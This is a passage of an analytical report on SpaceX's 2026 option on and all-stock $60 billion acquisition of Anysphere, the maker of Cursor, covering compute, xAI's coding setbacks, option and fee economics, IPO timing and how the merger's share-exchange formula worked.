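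Estimates of how much computing power SpaceX could offer vary. The investor Tunguz (2026) counted 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at Colossus. Asplund counted more than 700,000 chips in use or on the way across all the Colossus sites, and Futurum estimated the equivalent of about a million H100s. The last two estimates include newer sites, and Futurum's also counts each newer, faster chip as more than one H100.

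By Asplund's figures, SpaceX itself leased computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Google for $920 million a month, so IDC probably went too far in suggesting that nobody could rent capacity on this scale. Anysphere's difficulty was the price, because the $2 billion it was trying to raise in April would have paid for less than seven weeks of Anthropic's lease.

### Why the founders chose SpaceX over the $50 billion round

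Investors were ready to fund Anysphere as an independent company. On 17 April, Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported that the talks were advanced and that Andreessen Horowitz would co-lead the round, with Nvidia and possibly Thrive Capital taking part. The valuation did not include the new money, so the investors would have received a little under 4% of the company. Four days later Anysphere announced its partnership with SpaceX, and it dropped the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

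SpaceX offered 15% more than the roughly $52 billion that Anysphere would have been worth after the funding round. That is a small premium for control of a company growing so fast, so price alone doesn't explain the deal well. SpaceX could also supply the chips directly. Even without a purchase, Anysphere stood to receive $10 billion, mostly as computing power. That total was about five times what the investors were offering.

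The founders have published little about their reasons beyond this need. When the sale closed in August, Cursor promised stronger models that would also be cheaper to run. In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, the commentator Ethan Ding inferred that the founders had considered trying to build a $100 billion independent company and decided against the risk. This fits their choice to sell, but Ding offered no inside knowledge.

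Truell's best-known remark on the subject, "a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making", was most likely about staying independent. In Goel and Rollet's profile, the original source, a former employee remembers Truell saying this when he dismissed talk of selling the company. Business Insider's news report, *SpaceX Confirms It Is Buying AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), took the quotation from the profile a day later but has him telling employees this about the merger.

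That reading also explains why the April announcement surprised many employees. Truell had often talked about building the company for the long term. Partovi, an early investor who had no inside knowledge of the deal, considered him one of the founders least inclined to sell.

### Could Anysphere have stayed independent?

Anysphere had plenty of money. It had about $1 billion in cash in August 2025, raised $2.3 billion that November and could have raised another $2 billion in April. If it had spent little of this, it would have had about $5 billion. Leasing a tenth as much capacity as Anthropic leased from SpaceX, at the same rate, would cost $1.5 billion a year, so Anysphere could have paid for about three years of it even if Cursor made no profit.

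Anysphere's business was also improving. It had reached a small gross profit, its large customers were profitable, and it expected annualised revenue of more than $6 billion by the end of 2026. Composer 2, released before the partnership, showed that it could make a useful model by further training an open one. Competition between model suppliers also helped. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Dotan called it a possible life raft for Anysphere because it gave Cursor's customers an alternative to Anthropic.

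Independence also had commercial value, because a company with no tie to a particular laboratory could offer every laboratory's models. Anysphere gave up some of that independence when it joined SpaceX, and OpenAI announced within weeks of the closing that it would withdraw its models from Cursor.

The argument that Anysphere could not stay independent depends on how quickly the leading models were improving. kwokchain argued that cheap models with better margins would not be enough, and that competing with the best models would cost billions of dollars, if Anysphere could get the chips at all. Programmers could switch tools within a day if Claude Code did the job better. Anysphere would have had to finance several generations of its own models while Anthropic and OpenAI, which had far more money, trained theirs. It would also still have had to buy models from them at prices they set.

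Anysphere could probably have survived independently for several years, selling coding tools to large companies and building specialised models on open ones. It was much less likely to succeed in training a leading model from scratch with $5 billion and rented chips. Truell wanted the company to last for a generation and had told his staff in January that it needed its own model. That plan nearly required a partner with its own data centres, though a long-term lease or a minority investment might have provided the chips without a sale.

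## Why did SpaceX want an AI coding company?

In spring 2026 SpaceX owned more AI chips than it could use well, but few programmers chose its Grok models and Musk was unhappy with its coding team. Anysphere's Cursor was popular with programmers, but the company was short of chips. SpaceX told investors that Cursor would bring it training data, a place in programmers' daily work and a route to business customers. It could have got much of this through a partnership, so buying the company made sense mainly because it was the quickest way to get an experienced team and kept Cursor out of competitors' hands.

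### xAI's trouble with coding

On 11 February 2026, nine days after SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect, Musk split xAI into four groups, one of which worked on coding, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The others worked on Grok's chatbot and voice products, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard, a plan for AI agents that could do the work of a whole software company.

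A month later Musk told a conference that xAI was "currently behind on coding". The Information reported that he expected it to overtake its competitors by the middle of the year. On X he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026) linked the rebuilding to a gradual exodus of staff.

Some of those people left because of the coding product. Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026) described job cuts prompted by Musk's dissatisfaction with the coding division. "Fixers" he had brought in from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI dismissed several employees. Guodong Zhang, a co-founder who ran the first stage of Grok's training, lost his duties over problems with the coding product and resigned, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits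 xAI "was not built right first time around"* reported that six of the twelve co-founders had left since January. Only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained with Musk.

xAI was already recruiting from Anysphere by then. In March it hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two of Cursor's senior leaders, who were to report directly to Musk.

Even some SpaceX engineers were slow to use Grok for technical work because competing tools were better, and some xAI employees wrote code with Anthropic's Claude, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Musk's public remarks make these accounts plausible.

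Outside developers were also moving away from xAI's models. OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models with one account. In late 2025, xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there, about as many as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Tunguz found that the figure had fallen 90%, to 0.6 trillion, by April 2026, and he attributed the drop to competition from Chinese and American models.

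OpenRouter's figures cover only part of the market. They leave out a bank with its own Anthropic contract, a programmer with a Claude Code subscription, and someone who asks Grok a question on X. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so its numbers probably swing more than the whole market's. The figures also measure volume rather than revenue, and a cheap or free model can process a lot of text while earning little.

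Tunguz added that Anthropic was processing more than 100 times xAI's volume. If he meant OpenRouter alone, Anthropic would have been processing over 60 trillion tokens a week there, ten times its level a few months earlier, when the two companies had similar volumes. The comparison probably includes traffic from outside OpenRouter, or is wrong.

Grok was gaining users among ordinary consumers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 1 June draft of its prospectus, gives 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. That count includes people who used Grok only inside X, where it was easy to reach. Grok did much worse among developers, who could compare it with the alternatives.

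### More chips than Grok needed

The electrical capacity of SpaceX's AI computers grew from 0.3 gigawatts in March 2025 to about 1 gigawatt a year later, according to SpaceX's May prospectus. The company spent $12.7 billion on its AI segment's data centres and equipment in 2025.

xAI was getting little out of these machines. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, passed on a report by The Information that compared xAI's 11% with 43% to 46% at Meta and Google. The headline suggests that nearly nine in ten chips stood idle, but the figure measures something else. According to the Taiwanese technology site kocpc, it came from an internal memo by xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, and referred to model FLOPs utilisation. This is the useful arithmetic that chips do for a model, as a share of what they could do in theory. A chip can run all day and still score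 11% if it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Meta or Google could do as much useful work with 130,000 to 140,000 chips as xAI could with its 550,000. xAI therefore lacked good engineering, which more chips could not fix. Anysphere, by contrast, had trained competitive coding models while short of computing power.

In May SpaceX leased about 325,000 Nvidia chips, 59% of the reported 550,000, to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware suggested that the first Colossus site may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed, and reported that the site's mix of chip designs made it inefficient for training Grok. SpaceX wrote in the May prospectus that the lease let it earn money from "unused compute capacity", but by the June draft had changed the phrase to "a portion of the compute capacity".

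### Why coding was worth chasing

SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, according to *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026). Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026, a year after its launch, and Cursor had reached about $2 billion. SpaceX's whole AI segment, including advertising on X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

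OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of almost $21 billion. Jim Edwards' summary of its accounts, in the same Fortune newsletter as Nusca's report, gives no separate figure for Codex. Under its lease, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's total revenue in 2025. Anthropic needed that capacity for all its products, but Claude Code was among those that used the most.

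Tunguz called coding the most important market in AI, ahead of chatbots, search and image generation. Businesses pay for coding tools partly because a small time saving covers the price. If a programmer costs an employer $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month, a $200 monthly subscription pays for itself once it saves 1.6% of the programmer's time. The employer can also check the tool's work by running the code, whereas a marketing plan is harder to check.

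Agents also use far more computing power than chatbots. A chatbot's answer may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent can read two million tokens of code for a single task. Companies that charge by the token earn more from one busy programmer than from many people who ask occasional questions.

Truell predicted in late 2025 that people in other office jobs would also hand whole tasks to AI, which would use the same tools they did. SpaceX had the same ambition for Macrohard, but Toby Pohlen, the researcher leading it, had left xAI. Cursor was a working product with paying customers in programming, the one field where delegating tasks to AI in this way was already common.

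### Data from programmers at work

The first reason SpaceX gave for its interest in Cursor was data. It wrote that coding produces "context-rich, verifiable data" that can improve a model's training, and mentioned programmers' prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about how to structure software.

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to make a web page load faster. Cursor's first change breaks the login form, and a test fails. Its second change passes the tests, but the programmer rejects it because the code is hard to read. She accepts the third. A public code repository would hold only the third version, while a record of the session would also hold the request, the two rejected changes, the failed test and the programmer's objection.

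A laboratory can train a model on such a record in two ways. It can use the request and the tests for reinforcement learning, the second phase of Composer's training. It can also use the programmer's choice to teach the model to prefer readable code to code that merely works. The tests give a result within minutes, whereas it may take a year to learn whether a business plan written with AI was any good.

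xAI had a circular problem here. It needed this sort of data to improve Grok at coding, but programmers would not use a weak coding model, so its own tools produced little data. Cursor's users could break the circle.

SpaceX didn't have to buy Anysphere to get the data, though. Under the agreement the companies signed on 19 April, SpaceX supplied chips, and Anysphere contributed data, prompts, workflows, code and some of its staff. The companies would jointly own any model they developed together, and either could sell it without paying the other.

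Buying Anysphere made SpaceX's access to the data permanent. Under their partnership, each company kept the technology it had developed alone, so Composer still belonged to Anysphere. If it had stayed independent, Anysphere could later have made a similar agreement with another laboratory. Even permanent access would mostly help SpaceX catch up, because Anthropic and OpenAI could learn from the programmers who used Claude Code and Codex.

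### A place in the working day

SpaceX also expected coding to provide "sustained inference demand". Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and a programmer using several agents may need it all day. SpaceX hoped to build its models more directly into programmers' work, so it would not have to persuade each of them to open a new app.

Cursor's Auto setting chooses the model for the customer. As Cursor's owner, SpaceX could set Auto to send more requests to Grok. SpaceX would then avoid paying outside suppliers' profit margin on those requests, and more programmers would try Grok.

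Cursor's users might not stay with Grok even if SpaceX made it the default model. SpaceX's own engineers could use Grok easily, and some still preferred other tools. A Cursor customer who disliked Grok's answers could pick another model from a menu. SpaceX could also have supplied Grok to Cursor on ordinary commercial terms, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their models. Control of the default setting is valuable only once the model is good enough, so this reason for the purchase depends heavily on whether the training data improves Grok.

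### A route to business customers

In its June prospectus, SpaceX described plans to sell more AI to companies and governments. It already offered Grok Business, Grok Enterprise and a government version, and it intended to hire specialised salespeople and engineers who would work inside customers' organisations. It hoped Cursor would help it distribute its AI more widely.

Tunguz's main argument for the deal was that a company needs computing power, models and distribution to win in coding, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three. xAI had the chips and a model but had lost its developers. In his view, SpaceX was paying $10 billion for an option on "the distribution it couldn't retain".

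Selling software to a large company is slow because its security team, lawyers and managers all have to approve it. Anysphere had already been through this process at most of the Fortune 500. Adding a new model to a product the customer has already approved is usually much easier than getting a new supplier approved.

SpaceX had its own corporate customers, including United Airlines, Maersk and John Deere, but they bought internet connections from Starlink, and the people who choose an airline's in-flight internet rarely choose its programmers' tools.

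But if SpaceX pushed Grok too hard, it could drive away customers who valued Cursor's choice of models. SpaceX warned that Cursor's revenue after a purchase might "vary significantly from historical performance". Anysphere could also have sold Grok for a commission while staying independent, although it would have had little reason to favour Grok over Claude.

### The $28.5 trillion market

A company's total addressable market is what it could earn if it won every possible customer. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX estimated its own at up to $28.5 trillion. AI made up 93% of that, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Business software, the category Cursor belongs to, made up $22.7 trillion.

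SpaceX took the $22.7 trillion from the Digital Cooperation Organization's estimate of the world's digital economy in 2026. The organisation counts any economic activity that relies on digital technology or is significantly improved by it, including internet connections, electronic devices, cybersecurity, blockchain and robots. Very little of that is money that companies might spend on AI software. SpaceX also counted internet connections separately under Starlink, so some of the total appears twice.

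Its estimate for consumers is just as generous. SpaceX assumed that everyone in its market aged ten or over would pay an average of $12 a month for an AI subscription, which comes to $760 billion a year.

These figures are of little use in judging whether Cursor was a good purchase, since its annualised revenue of $3 billion was about 0.013% of the $22.7 trillion. They do more to explain the timing. SpaceX was presenting itself to stock-market investors as an AI company, and it announced its option on Anysphere a month before it published the prospectus. Investors could then see that SpaceX had a link to a business product that people already paid for. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Reveals It's Really an AI Company* (2026) calls the option a "strategic signal" in an offering where investors are otherwise paying for a vision.

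But SpaceX didn't need to own Anysphere to send that signal. It sold its shares to the public while it held only the option, and signed the merger agreement afterwards.

### Building, licensing or renting instead

SpaceX had three alternatives to a purchase, and by the time it signed the merger agreement it had tried all of them.

| Choice | What SpaceX gained | Main drawback | When |
|---|---|---|---|
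| Build its own coding tool | Full control, with no new shares to issue | Few users and a depleted team | First Grok Build, May 2026 |
| License data and work together | Cursor's data, help from its staff, joint models | Anysphere could later work with a competitor | April 2026 |
| Rent out spare chips | $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic | The chips help a competitor | May 2026 |
| Buy Anysphere | Its staff, customers, data and models | $60 billion in new shares, and a risk of losing customers | Agreed June 2026 |

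Anthropic built a successful coding agent without buying a code editor, but it already had a strong coding model when it launched Claude Code. xAI lacked one, and would have had to improve its model, build a tool and win back developers at the same time, soon after losing half its founders. With enough money and chips, it could probably have done this in a year or two, but Musk had promised to pass his competitors by the middle of 2026.

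Renting out its chips was by far the safest way for SpaceX to make money from them. Anthropic pays about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour. SpaceX used a typical rental price of $3.33 an hour in its own market estimate, based on what specialised cloud companies charged in 2025. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's price also covers storage and networking and may include newer chips. At Anthropic's rate, every 10,000 chips that SpaceX set aside for Cursor would cost it about $38 million a month in lost rent.

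The rental income might not last, however. Anthropic agreed to pay until May 2029, but after the first three months either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. With one very large customer that was also a competitor, SpaceX had good reason to find its own use for the computing capacity. SpaceX also said it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic's, so it did not have to stop renting to Anthropic in order to buy Anysphere.

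Licensing is the hardest alternative to dismiss. It gave SpaceX the data, a joint model and some of Anysphere's expertise, and 24/7 Wall St. pointed out that the $10 billion collaboration was a far smaller commitment than a $60 billion purchase that would dilute shareholders. But a licence could not give SpaceX lasting control over Anysphere's team. Morningstar's *SpaceX* identified the main benefit of the purchase as a team that could quickly start refining Grok for coding. SpaceX's accounting plans are consistent with this. It expected to record most of the price as goodwill, the amount left after a buyer has valued everything it can list separately. Under accounting rules, goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce. SpaceX also planned special incentives to keep Anysphere's employees.

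The purchase also kept other companies from buying Anysphere. OpenAI had already tried, and SpaceX would have been in a weak position if a competitor had bought its new partner.

Analysts disagreed about whether these reasons justified the $60 billion price. Tunguz thought each company had what the other lacked. Morningstar considered the deal roughly neutral for shareholders, because better sales to businesses would roughly offset the dilution from the new shares. It lowered its estimate of a SpaceX share's value from $63 to $62 but raised its most optimistic estimate from $154 to $169. By those estimates, the purchase was a gamble that would bring shareholders a large gain if SpaceX's AI plans succeeded and a loss in some less favorable cases.

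24/7 Wall St. wrote that a full purchase would become more attractive if the partnership produced results first. SpaceX signed the deal eleven days later, three weeks before the release of Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor. But the two companies had been training a model together for months, so SpaceX knew more than outside investors did.

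## What did the April 2026 option give each side?

On 19 April 2026 Anysphere gave SpaceX the right to buy it for $60 billion. If SpaceX declined, it would owe Anysphere $10 billion. In the meantime the two companies would train AI models together on SpaceX's chips. Anysphere could expect either a sale at twice its last valuation or the $10 billion, and in return it gave up the chance of a higher price.

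SpaceX announced the arrangement two days later in a 72-word post on X. Granda (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, that the post left open whether the agreement was binding and whether anyone else could still bid. Investors learned most of the terms from SpaceX's prospectus and, in June, from the merger agreement.

### A call option with the fee at the end

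A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price within a set time. The holder usually pays for this right upfront. Suppose a builder pays a farmer $10,000 for the right to buy a field for $500,000 within a year. The $10,000 is gone whether or not she buys, so she ignores it when deciding and buys the field if it is worth more than $500,000 to her.

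SpaceX would pay the $10 billion only if it did not buy Anysphere, so it would do better to buy at $60 billion whenever the company was worth more than $50 billion to it. At a worth of $50 billion, either choice would lose $10 billion. At $55 billion, buying would lose $5 billion and declining would still lose $10 billion. At $45 billion, buying would lose $15 billion, so SpaceX would do better to decline.

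SpaceX would spend $60 billion in total if it bought Anysphere and $10 billion if it didn't. It would have spent the same amounts if it had paid $10 billion at the start for the right to buy the company for another $50 billion. Tunguz's description of the $10 billion as the price of the option is therefore correct only if the purchase price is counted as $50 billion instead of $60 billion.

The table shows the result for four possible values of Anysphere, in billions of dollars, assuming the company is worth the same to SpaceX as to its own shareholders.

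| Worth of Anysphere | SpaceX's better choice | SpaceX's gain or loss | What Anysphere's shareholders end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Decline | −10 | 40 (the company and the fee) |
| 45 | Decline | −10 | 55 (the company and the fee) |
| 55 | Buy | −5 | 60 |
| 80 | Buy | +20 | 60 |

Anysphere's shareholders come out ahead whenever the company is worth less than $60 billion, and SpaceX takes all the gain above that. SpaceX can lose at most $10 billion.

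The $50 billion threshold leaves out anything SpaceX would keep if it didn't buy Anysphere. If a jointly owned model were worth $3 billion to SpaceX with or without the purchase, declining would cost it a net $7 billion, and buying would make financial sense only if Anysphere were worth more than $53 billion to it.

Granda expected SpaceX to buy if the joint training produced a leading coding model and to walk away if it failed. But failure would have given SpaceX reason to walk away only if Anysphere's worth to it had also fallen below the threshold, and investors had been ready to value Anysphere at about $52 billion before any joint model existed. In early June, Fortune (2026) judged the purchase highly likely because declining would be so expensive.

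### Was the $10 billion a breakup fee?

ABI Research called the $10 billion a breakup fee, and Granda called it the largest in history. A company normally pays a breakup fee for abandoning a merger it has already agreed to, but SpaceX had not agreed to a merger in April.

SpaceX's June prospectus divides the sum between two contracts. The option agreement sets a termination fee of $1.5 billion, and the Compute Agreement, which covers the joint work, sets a "deferred services fee" of $8.5 billion. SpaceX would owe both fees if it ended the option agreement, or if Anysphere ended it because SpaceX had seriously breached it and had not fixed the breach after a warning.

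SpaceX would have had to pay the fees in cash, so the $8.5 billion was not a credit for computing power. If the fees fell due before its IPO, however, SpaceX would have paid them in Class A shares, so it would not have needed to find $10 billion in cash while still private.

The prospectus summary gives no separate rule for what would happen if the option expired. SpaceX's April announcement listed only two outcomes, a purchase or a $10 billion payment, so SpaceX would presumably have owed the $10 billion if it had let the deadline pass.

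By the wording of the contracts, 85% of the money was pay for services. But SpaceX would owe nothing for the services if it bought the company, which is odd for a service fee, and the amount was enormous for the work involved. Anysphere had about 300 employees, only some of whom worked on the project. Spread over all of them, $8.5 billion comes to about $28 million each for at most eight months of work. Anysphere's data and code had value too, but it is hard to believe that they accounted for most of the fee.

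The $1.5 billion termination fee is 2.5% of the $60 billion purchase price, and companies usually set such fees at a few per cent. The full $10 billion is almost 17%. Fortune's phrase, "breakup and service fees", matches the contracts best, but the press was right that SpaceX would owe the whole sum if it walked away.

The June merger agreement included an ordinary termination fee, which RTTNews put at $10 billion. According to w.media's *SpaceX exercises option to acquire Cursor for US$ 60 billion* (2026), SpaceX would owe up to that amount if it pulled out, and $4 billion if competition authorities blocked the deal. SpaceX completed the purchase, so it owed no termination fee.

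### What each company supplied

Anysphere could have rented SpaceX's chips as an ordinary customer, without granting the option. According to The American Bazaar, there were reports about a week before the April announcement that xAI would rent computing power to Anysphere, which planned to train its next model on tens of thousands of xAI's chips.

SpaceX and Anysphere signed the Compute Agreement on the same day as the option. Anysphere would share its data, code, technical documentation and staff in return for capacity on SpaceX's clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The two companies would work on existing models, including Grok, and might develop new ones together.

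In its announcement, Cursor described this work as a way to train better Composer models and mentioned neither Grok nor the option. But SpaceX told its investors that it expected Cursor's data to improve Grok.

SpaceX has not said how many chips it promised Anysphere. Its often-repeated figure of a million H100 equivalents describes all of Colossus, not Anysphere's share. The price of the chips is also unknown. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* noted that the merger agreement mentions the Compute Agreement without giving its terms. Granda guessed that Anysphere got the chips at cost or below.

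The value of Anysphere's computing can be roughly estimated from what Anthropic pays SpaceX, about $3,850 per chip per month. If Anysphere used 50,000 chips, renting them at that rate would have cost about $190 million a month, or $1.6 billion from 19 April to the end of the year. Even if Anysphere got them free, their use would have been worth less than a fifth of the services fee.

As soon as the partnership ended, SpaceX could give the chips to someone else, and it would still have what its engineers had learned from Anysphere's staff, code and data. This gave Anysphere good reason to insist on a large payment if SpaceX declined to buy, and may be why the contract tied most of the $10 billion to services.

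### Why SpaceX waited until after its IPO

SpaceX had confidentially filed for its IPO at the start of April. Doolpa's *SpaceX Strikes $60B Option Deal to Acquire Cursor* (2026) gave two reasons for SpaceX to go public before buying Anysphere. It would not have to amend its confidential filings, and it could pay with publicly traded shares instead of cash.

The option let SpaceX describe the purchase in its listing filings as only a possibility. For a definite $60 billion purchase, it would have had to amend the filings while regulators were reviewing them, and perhaps add more of Anysphere's financial accounts, which could have delayed the listing.

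The prospectus supports Doolpa's other reason. If the purchase closed after the IPO, SpaceX would pay in Class A shares, valued at their average market price over the seven trading days before closing. A private company has no market price, so the two sides would have had to agree on SpaceX's value. SpaceX's merger with xAI in February valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, but by April there was talk of a $2 trillion listing. At the lower value, $60 billion would buy 4.8% of SpaceX, and at the higher one only 3%. Anysphere's shareholders would have argued for the lower value and SpaceX for the higher. Once the shares were trading, they could use the market price instead. Listed shares are also easier to sell, though the merger agreement included some restrictions on resale.

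The option also let SpaceX watch Anysphere's sales and the joint training for two months before deciding whether to buy.

Only Anysphere committed itself to a sale in April, though Benzinga suggested that the key decision may have been made then because SpaceX already held the option. SpaceX probably decided to buy before its shares began trading. IDC counted just two trading days between the debut and the exercise of the option, which is hardly enough time for lawyers to draft a $60 billion merger agreement.

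Reports disagree about SpaceX's deadline to exercise the option. SiliconANGLE and Doolpa reported that it had until the end of 2026, while ABI Research reported that it had until 30 days after the IPO. Both could be right if the year-end deadline was included in case the IPO was late. SpaceX signed the merger agreement one day after the IPO closed, well before either deadline.

### What the prospectus told investors

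SpaceX disclosed the $60 billion price, the method for counting the shares, both fees and its reasons for wanting Anysphere, although Granda had predicted that the timing would let it leave the details of Cursor out of its prospectus. It also reported that Anysphere had $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and $550 million in liabilities on 31 January.

Few people paid attention to the option at first, according to Fortune. That changed in June, when SpaceX added a warning that it "may issue a significant amount of equity in connection with future transactions". Some Wall Street observers took this as a hint that SpaceX would buy Tesla, Musk's car company. Fortune also connected the warning with Cursor.

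Investors could have estimated the dilution from a purchase, but they could not have known whether SpaceX would go ahead with it. At the IPO price of $135 a share, a $60 billion purchase would require about 444 million new shares, equal to 3.4% of the 13.18 billion that SpaceX had outstanding in July.

Granda objected more broadly that the option made SpaceX, which he considered promising, harder to judge just before it sold shares to the public. He valued its rocket and satellite businesses at around $1.5 trillion and thought the remainder of a $2 trillion price would depend on a story about AI. The option committed SpaceX to spend at least $10 billion more on that story.

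### A fixed price while both companies grew

The $60 billion purchase price stayed the same while SpaceX's value rose. The June values in this table are estimates based on the July share count. The share price for 15 June comes from RTTNews's report of the next day's rise.

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of SpaceX | $60 billion as a share of that value | New shares needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
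| February, xAI merger | Not listed | $1.25 trillion | 4.8% | – |
| 11 June, IPO price | $135.00 | $1.78 trillion | 3.4% | 444 million |
| 15 June, close | $192.50 | $2.54 trillion | 2.4% | 312 million |
| 16 June, during trading | $212.11 | $2.80 trillion | 2.1% | 283 million |

As SpaceX's share price rose, its shareholders would give up a smaller part of the company, but that part would still be worth $60 billion at market prices. The rise made Anysphere cheaper only if the market was overvaluing SpaceX. If the shares were worth half their market price, for example, SpaceX would be paying $30 billion in real value. The number of shares depended on trading just before the purchase closed in August, not on the June prices.

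Because the price was fixed in dollars, Anysphere's shareholders did not gain from SpaceX's rise in value before the closing. If they had instead agreed in April to take 3% of SpaceX, worth $60 billion at the rumoured $2 trillion valuation, that stake would have been worth about $84 billion on 16 June. The fixed price also protected them from losing money if SpaceX's listing went badly.

Anysphere's annualised revenue also grew, from $2 billion in April to $3 billion by May. In April investors had been willing to pay about 25 times that revenue. At the same multiple in May, Anysphere would have been worth about $75 billion, and the option would have let SpaceX buy it for about $15 billion less. A buyer without an option would probably have had to raise its offer.

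### What the option did to rival bids

SpaceX's option was exclusive, so a competitor could not buy Anysphere unless SpaceX gave up its right. A competitor willing to pay $80 billion would have had to wait, possibly until the end of the year. By then Anysphere would have had another $10 billion in cash, almost four times what it held in January, and less need to sell.

The option also made new shares in Anysphere much less attractive. The company was reportedly hours from closing its $2 billion funding round when SpaceX announced the deal, according to Futurum. If SpaceX used its option, investors in that round could gain only about 15%, however fast Cursor grew. Venture investors accept the risk of losses because a few of their companies may multiply in value many times over, and Anysphere no longer offered that chance.

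Anysphere took a commercial risk as well. Futurum warned that Cursor's business customers would not know for about six months who would own their supplier, what would happen to their data or whether Cursor would stay neutral between models. Some might leave during that time. If SpaceX then declined to buy, Anysphere would have to win them back while competing with a company that had studied its methods.

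If SpaceX had declined to buy Anysphere after its own IPO, it would have had to pay Anysphere about 12% of the cash it had just raised. Anysphere could have spent that money on chips and on models to compete with Grok.

Granda thought Cursor was the clear winner. That was a fair judgement in April, because Anysphere would do better than its market value whether or not SpaceX bought it. By June its revenue had grown by half, and it had given up the chance of a higher price, which was now worth much more.

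## How did the all-stock terms work, and how many shares did SpaceX issue?

SpaceX issued about 391 million new Class A shares to buy Anysphere on 14 August 2026, increasing its share count by about 3%. It also took over employee awards that could add another 73.5 million shares. The companies had fixed the price at $60 billion, but the number of shares depended on SpaceX's stock price in the days before the closing. By then the stock had fallen from more than $200 to about $129, so the deal diluted SpaceX's shareholders more than it would have at June prices.

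### How the merger worked

A buyer can purchase a private company's shares from each holder separately, but anyone who refuses to sell remains a part-owner. In a merger, holders of a majority of the votes can decide for everyone. The agreement that SpaceX published on 16 June allowed it to cancel the deal if Anysphere did not deliver written approval from such a majority within 48 hours. Anysphere was unlikely to miss the deadline, because its directors had approved the merger unanimously and the company had been asking its main shareholders for promises of support since April.

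SpaceX carried out the merger through a subsidiary, X67 Inc. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer and X67's president, signed for both companies. When the companies filed a certificate of merger in Delaware, X67 merged into Anysphere and ceased to exist. Anysphere's old shares became rights to receive SpaceX shares, and SpaceX's stake in X67 became 1,000 new Anysphere shares, which made SpaceX Anysphere's only owner.

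Anysphere kept its contracts, licences and software because it survived the merger as a company. If it had merged into X67 instead, its lawyers might have had to transfer thousands of customer contracts. The structure did not protect Anysphere against change-of-control clauses, which let one party leave a contract if the other is taken over.

Anysphere's shareholders received the same number of SpaceX shares for each common share as for each preferred share. Startups usually give common shares to employees and preferred shares to investors, and preferred shares often entitle investors to get their money back first in a sale. That right matters when a company sells for less than its investors put in, but Anysphere sold for almost 18 times the money it had raised.

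Anysphere shareholders who opposed the merger could ask a Delaware court to set a fair value for their shares and receive that amount in cash. They had little reason to, since SpaceX was paying twice Anysphere's last valuation. The closing conditions did not include a vote by SpaceX's shareholders, and Musk could have won such a vote alone.

The two companies also designed the merger to count as a "reorganization" under American tax law. Shareholders who swap stock in such a deal normally owe no tax until they sell the new shares, whereas a cash sale would have been taxed immediately. If the companies' lawyers had doubted that the merger qualified, SpaceX would have had to merge Anysphere into a second subsidiary right afterwards to get the same tax treatment.

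### How the formula set the number of shares

The companies divided $60 billion by the number of Anysphere shares to get a value per share, then divided that value by SpaceX's average share price. The result was the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares that Anysphere shareholders would receive for each share they held.

Anysphere's share count was "fully diluted", meaning it included shares the company had promised but not yet issued. On 18 April Anysphere had 40,224,182 shares outstanding. Employees also held options to buy 5,056,582 shares at set prices and 1,786,733 restricted stock units, which are promises to give an employee a share once a condition is met, usually time worked. Together these make about 47.1 million shares, so the $60 billion price valued each one at about $1,275. The exchange ratio would have been 6.4 with SpaceX shares at $200 and 10.2 with them at $125.

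The treatment of options slightly favoured SpaceX. An employee must pay the exercise price to turn an option into a share, and buyers often add this expected cash to the purchase price. SpaceX counted every option as a full share but added nothing to the $60 billion. If the average exercise price were $100, for example, SpaceX would eventually collect about $500 million from Anysphere's options.

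The agreement valued SpaceX's stock at the volume-weighted average of its closing prices on the seven trading days before the merger closed, so days with heavier trading counted for more. For example, if the stock closed at $120 on a day when 100 million shares traded and at $140 on a day when 50 million traded, the plain average would be $130, but the weighted average would be $126.67.

Averaging the share price made the number of shares issued depend less on chance. A 5% difference in the final price would have changed the total by more than 20 million shares. If SpaceX had still been private, the companies would have used its latest quarterly tax valuation instead.

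### Who carried the risk of a falling share price

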